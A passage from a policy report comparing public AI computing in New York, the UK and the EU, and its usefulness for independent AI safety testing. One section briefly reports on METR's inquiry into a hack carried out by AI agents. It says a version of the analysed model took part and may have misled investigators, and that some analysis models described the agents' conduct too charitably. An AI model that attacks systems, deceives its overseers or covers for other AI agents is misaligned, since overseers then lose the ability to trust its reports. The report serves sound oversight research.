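Company clusters are far larger. In July 2025 Elon Musk wrote that his company xAI was training models on 230,000 GPUs in one cluster, Colossus 1, including 30,000 GB200s, the type in Beta. Counting the others as H100s gives about 276,000 H100-equivalents, 300 times what Empire AI has now. Musk also said xAI would soon start up the first of 550,000 newer chips at a second site, so the gap is probably wider today.

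Empire AI cannot reproduce the training of a frontier model. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024. Alpha and Beta together would need almost four years to provide that much computing, even if nobody else used them.

Testing a finished model takes much less computing power. If the developer has published the weights, researchers can copy them onto Empire AI and study the model as they like. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and each of Beta's racks has roughly 13 terabytes of GPU memory. Researchers could run such a model thousands of times, look for the internal causes of its behaviour, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. More chips allow more of this work, but a few hundred are enough to do a lot of it.

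Closed models are different because their weights stay with the developer. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June through an API, which let its staff send requests to the model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR needed few chips for this, but it needed OpenAI's consent. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

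The inquiry into the Hugging Face hack shows how little the number of chips can matter. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that METR received about $400,000 in API credits from OpenAI but took no payment. At the $4 an hour assumed earlier for renting an H100, that sum would buy 100,000 H100-hours, which Alpha and Beta could supply in under five days. The inquiry probably used less computing than that, since API prices usually include a profit margin.

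Empire AI could not have supplied the access that METR had at OpenAI. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says that the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

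A public machine might have helped with the analysis. The three people had more material than they could read, so they relied on AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. Stan reported that they could not rule out that it had misled them. According to Semafor, some of the models adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were investigating and described the agents' conduct too charitably. An open-weight model running on Empire AI could have provided a second analysis with no tie to OpenAI.

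OpenAI would first have had to let the transcripts leave its premises, and Empire AI is not ready to receive them. In its guide, Columbia warns researchers not to put sensitive data on the system, which is not certified for it. The consortium expects to have part of Beta certified by late 2026 or early 2027, but mainly for health records. A developer would want much stronger protection before sending the weights of a frontier model.

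New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large frontier developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Binghamton centre will work with the new office at the state's request, but the act does not oblige companies to let the centre test their models. For closed models, the centre will therefore depend on invitations, much as METR does and as the UK AI Security Institute largely does. A proposed second version of the act would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The centre would benefit only if it obtained a licence itself or if the auditors could share their access with it.

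## The UK AI Research Resource and the EU's AI Factories

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK's national pool of supercomputers for artificial intelligence. Its EU counterparts, the AI Factories, combine shared supercomputers with training and technical advice. Both programmes have far more computing power in operation than Empire AI does, and they admit companies as well as universities. The UK also guarantees time on its machines to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

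### Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith

AIRR began with two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. Dawn gave early users access to about 400 chips in 2024, but the full service opened in July 2025, when ministers launched Isambard-AI. Nine months later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that neither machine had grown since the launch, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cambridge launched another system, Zenith, in June 2026. By November the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page offered time on Isambard-AI and Zenith and no longer mentioned Dawn.

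| Machine | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | about 5,450 | running since July 2025 |
| Dawn | 1,024 Intel Max 1550 | about 870 | not on AIRR's list in November 2026 |
| Zenith | AMD MI355X | at most about 5,200 | launched June 2026 |

The GH200's GPU has the same rated speed as an H100, and Intel rates Dawn's chips at about 839 teraFLOPS each. The Zenith figure is only an upper limit. According to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026), the money was meant to increase the centre's power sixfold. Reaching six times Dawn's 16-bit speed would take about 2,050 of AMD's chips, and the £36 million would then come to roughly £17,500 per chip, including the rest of the system. That price looks too low, so the sixfold claim probably uses a less demanding measure.

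Isambard-AI alone has about six times the capacity of Alpha and Beta in New York. The UK government announced £225 million for it in November 2023, and it was running 20 months later. Official spending totals for the two original machines vary. The government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gives £300 million for the first phase, while its *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, updated in June 2026, gives expected spending of about £350 million by 2030. The later figure presumably includes several years of running costs.

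### A twentyfold expansion by 2030

DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a plan from what was then the science and technology department, promises to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. The roadmap does not say how precise those calculations have to be, and chips do less precise arithmetic much faster. The starting figure matches Nvidia's rating for 8-bit numbers, with a shortcut that skips some of the zeros:

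5,448 chips × 3.96 petaFLOPS ≈ 21.6 exaFLOPS

On the same measure, 420 exaFLOPS would be about 106,000 H100-equivalents. But Nvidia also rates its Blackwell chips for 4-bit numbers, at around 20 petaFLOPS each. If officials used that rating, 21,000 Blackwells would meet the target while supplying only about 53,000 H100-equivalents. Whether the UK has met its target in 2030 could therefore depend on which numerical precision officials use.

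The expansion's budget is tight but possibly sufficient. The first phase cost £300 million for 21 exaFLOPS, or about £14 million per exaFLOPS. The expansion has to add 399 more for roughly £1 billion, or £2.5 million per exaFLOPS, so the price must fall by more than 80 per cent. Chip prices fall quickly for a given speed, and switching to 4-bit ratings would make the cost per exaFLOPS look lower still.

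A bigger worry is how much AIRR's expansion depends on one machine. In June 2026 ministers announced £750 million for an AI supercomputer that they plan to deploy in 2030, as part of a wider plan to support British chip companies (UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*). The roadmap had already set aside about £750 million for expanding AIRR, so this is probably the same money. It is separate from the "up to £750 million" for a general scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027. Commercial systems could overtake the AIRR machine's specifications before it opens (The Next Web's *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*, 2026).

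The design is also technically risky because it mixes established chips with new ones. The June plan included £150 million for novel inference chips, which run finished models rather than train them, and the government meant to spend it that summer. In early December it announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (UK government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026)). This appears to be the same purchase, made some months late. The state is acting as an early customer for products not yet on the market, which may be good industrial policy, but researchers can't use the chips yet.

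Government plans for AIRR have also changed repeatedly. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £500 million for AIRR and £800 million for Edinburgh, saying that its predecessor had announced the money without budgeting for it. Five months later, in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, it adopted the twentyfold target and promised a new facility that would double capacity. Zenith is the only large addition since then, and even at the upper estimate in the table, it falls slightly short of doubling what Isambard-AI provides.

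### Who gets time, and who decides

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, handles most applications. Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The routes differ mainly in size:

| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours per project | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | newcomers and teams testing their code | up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | small and medium-sized companies | up to 20,000 | 3 months |
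| Innovator (closed January 2026) | larger research and development projects | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |
| AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | projects in six priority fields | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

A nonprofit that tests AI models could apply through Gateway, where 10,000 GPU hours would run eight GPUs for about seven weeks. The largest Open Access award would run 160 GPUs for a year. The Open Access call offered up to 8 million GPU hours in total, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year of continuous operation.

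The UK government's *AI open access call* requires applicants to review up to five of one another's proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline loses their own application. Separate pools prevent reviewers from improving their own chances by marking a rival down. The scores sort proposals into three tiers, and a partial lottery helps choose among the strong ones when there isn't enough computing time for all of them. UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which is now responsible for AIRR, make the final decision. Using applicants as reviewers spares UKRI from finding hundreds of outside experts, but competitors may read a company's plans.

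The computing is free, but businesses must contribute their own money to the project. Under the subsidy rules, computing can make up at most 70 per cent of a small company's eligible costs for a feasibility study or industrial research. A small company that receives computing time worth £70,000 must therefore cover at least £30,000 of other costs. For a medium-sized company developing a product, the limit is 35 per cent.

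Ministers strongly influence priorities. Anyone may apply, but the government prefers a few ambitious projects to many small ones, an approach the roadmap calls "Inclusivity, but not equality". Open Access covers engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. An earlier call offered between 200,000 and 1 million hours for similar subjects. UKRI and BIST can also pause a project to make room for urgent national needs.

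Two government bodies, AISI and Sovereign AI, get capacity of their own and decide how to use it. Sovereign AI is a £500 million state venture fund that passes computing time on to the British companies it backs. The roadmap promises both bodies "dedicated" access but does not give a percentage for either, so outside applicants can't tell how much of Isambard-AI is left for them.

### What safety researchers receive

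AISI may use its reserved time to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and study the risks of the most capable systems. It has advertised "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of computing, but that was the value of entire national programmes, not AISI's share. Without a public figure for that share in GPU-hours, nobody outside government can tell whether the guarantee is generous.

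Independent safety researchers have no such guarantee, and safety is not among the six Open Access fields. An interpretability study might qualify under AI for scientific discovery, as the development of "novel algorithms". Otherwise the researchers would be limited to the smaller Gateway awards. Another route is AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. When it opened in July 2025 with £15 million, it included up to £5 million in cloud credits, which came from Amazon rather than AIRR.

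A much larger corporate offer followed in October 2026, when Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026). At the $4 an hour assumed earlier, $50 million a year would buy 12.5 million H100-hours, 50% more than the whole Open Access call. Most of the computing would go to the wider safety community, with a portion for groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College.

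Nvidia announced the gift before any of it was under contract. It still had to choose providers and agree terms, and the gift's stated value is Nvidia's own figure. Nvidia's cloud partners will supply the computing on Nvidia's chips, and the research will use Nvidia's software for agents. Critics of NAIRR's donors worry about this kind of dependence. But Nvidia does not mainly develop the closed models that most need testing, so its conflict of interest is milder than OpenAI's or Anthropic's would be.

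### Is the British capacity enough?

The first official evaluation is favourable. London Economics, a consultancy working for the government, called the speed of AIRR's launch "remarkable" and found that the machines met demand during the study period (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, though they had received the computing free and so had little reason to criticise it.

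The evaluation also found early signs that capacity was becoming a constraint, particularly as Sovereign AI's companies took up their allocations. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users after Isambard-AI's first year. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, said that demand had been "pent up".

A companion study for the government estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI computing. It's far too early to observe most of that return.

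Another consultancy, Technopolis, forecast demand, but its figures are hard to reconcile. Salmon reports its estimates that UK users currently need 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031, and that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of current demand. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion hours would keep some 565,000 H100s running all year, a hundred times the size of Isambard-AI. The percentage may describe the survey respondents, who were disproportionately existing users of national machines. Either way, the forecast is weak support for any particular target, and waiting lists and rejection rates would be better evidence.

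### How an AI Factory works

An AI Factory consists of a supercomputer, or a share of one, and a staff who help startups, smaller companies and researchers use it. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking runs the programme. It is a Luxembourg-based body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. The EU's member governments added the factories to EuroHPC's legal mandate in 2024.

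The EU pays up to half the purchase price of a new AI supercomputer, and the host countries pay the rest. EuroHPC controls a share of the computing time in proportion to the EU's contribution, and the hosts allocate the remainder under their own rules. An Italian startup can therefore apply to EuroHPC for time on a machine in Finland, or to Italy's national programme for time on one in Bologna.

By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 factories in 16 member states, over three rounds worth roughly €2.5 billion in EU and national money. It had also approved 13 "antennas", smaller offices that give their countries remote access to a factory. One is in the UK, which belongs to EuroHPC despite having left the EU.

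Nineteen factories does not mean 19 new machines, because several began by offering services on supercomputers that already existed. The four largest systems account for most of the capacity:

| Machine, late 2025 | Host | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | about 24,000 |
| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | 11,912 AMD MI250X | about 4,600 |
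| MareNostrum 5 | Barcelona, Spain | 4,480 Nvidia H100 | about 4,500 |
| Leonardo | Bologna, Italy | 13,824 Nvidia A100 | about 4,400 |
| Total | | | about 37,500 |

The total is nearly seven times the capacity of Isambard-AI, but the EU has more than six times as many people as the UK. Climate scientists, physicists and others use the same machines, so AI projects get only part of the computing time.

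New hardware has been slow to arrive. EuroHPC selected the Finnish-led factory in December 2024 but didn't choose the French company Bull to lead the €387 million contract for the factory's supercomputer, LUMI-AI, until September 2026 (Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). Chips improve fast enough for those 21 months to matter. The UK took about as long to get from funding Isambard-AI to switching it on. Six countries are sharing the cost of the Finnish factory, and a joint purchase on that scale involves more negotiation than one government buying from one supplier.

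EuroHPC handles applications much faster than procurement. In 2025 it introduced three tracks for companies. "Playground" offers beginners up to 5,000 GPU-hours, "Fast Lane" offers more experienced users up to 50,000, and "Large Scale" is for larger requests. EuroHPC aimed to decide within two working days for the smallest requests and about ten for the largest, compared with up to three months at NAIRR. Startups and smaller companies pay nothing for research and innovation projects, while ordinary commercial use carries a fee. Academic researchers apply through separate calls, which are also free. Applicants generally have to be in the EU or in a country that takes part in the relevant EU programme.

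### The gigafactories

The EU's AI gigafactory scheme is separate and much larger, and is intended for training very large models. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced it in February 2025 with a €20 billion fund for four or five sites, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. If those were Blackwells, one site would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough to train such models and more than six times the combined total of the four machines above.

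AI Factories use public money, while private investors are supposed to provide most of the capital for gigafactories and recover it from paying customers. EU governments adopted the legal basis for gigafactories in January 2026, as an amendment to the EuroHPC regulation. It lets the EU pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, provided that the participating countries contribute at least as much.

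An informal call for gigafactories in 2025 drew 76 non-binding proposals in 16 member states, but the Commission's date for the formal competition slipped from late 2025 into 2026. Sites of this size take years to build, so as of late 2026 the gigafactories should count as announced rather than usable capacity.

It is less clear who would use the gigafactories. Few European companies train models at that scale, and American cloud providers already compete for the customers who only want to run models. Supporters answer that Europe lacks such developers partly because it lacks the computing power, and that hospitals, defence ministries and manufacturers will want a supplier outside US control. Both sides could be right, which makes a gigafactory a much riskier investment than an AI Factory, since an AI Factory still serves scientists when it is half empty. Investors in a half-empty gigafactory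 would be seeking a bailout.

### Different aims, and little European capacity for safety

The EU says it is building all this for competitiveness, technological independence and "trustworthy AI". In practice, the last mostly means helping European companies build products that comply with EU law. None of the company tracks that EuroHPC opened in 2025 reserved time for safety research or for testing other companies' models. Safety researchers could apply through the academic calls, and JUPITER would be excellent for studying large open-weight models, but their proposals would compete with every other scientific use of AI.

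Growth and national independence are just as prominent in British policy. The UK differs in having reserved some capacity on its public machines for a safety body, though it won't say how much.

There has been little independent scrutiny of the AI Factories because most of the new machines are not yet running. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, examined the bloc's wider AI policy in May 2024. It found that EU investment was not keeping pace with global leaders and that the Commission lacked the tools and information to coordinate with national governments. The factories are partly a response to the criticism about investment, but they make coordination harder because each one depends on a different group of governments to pay half its cost.
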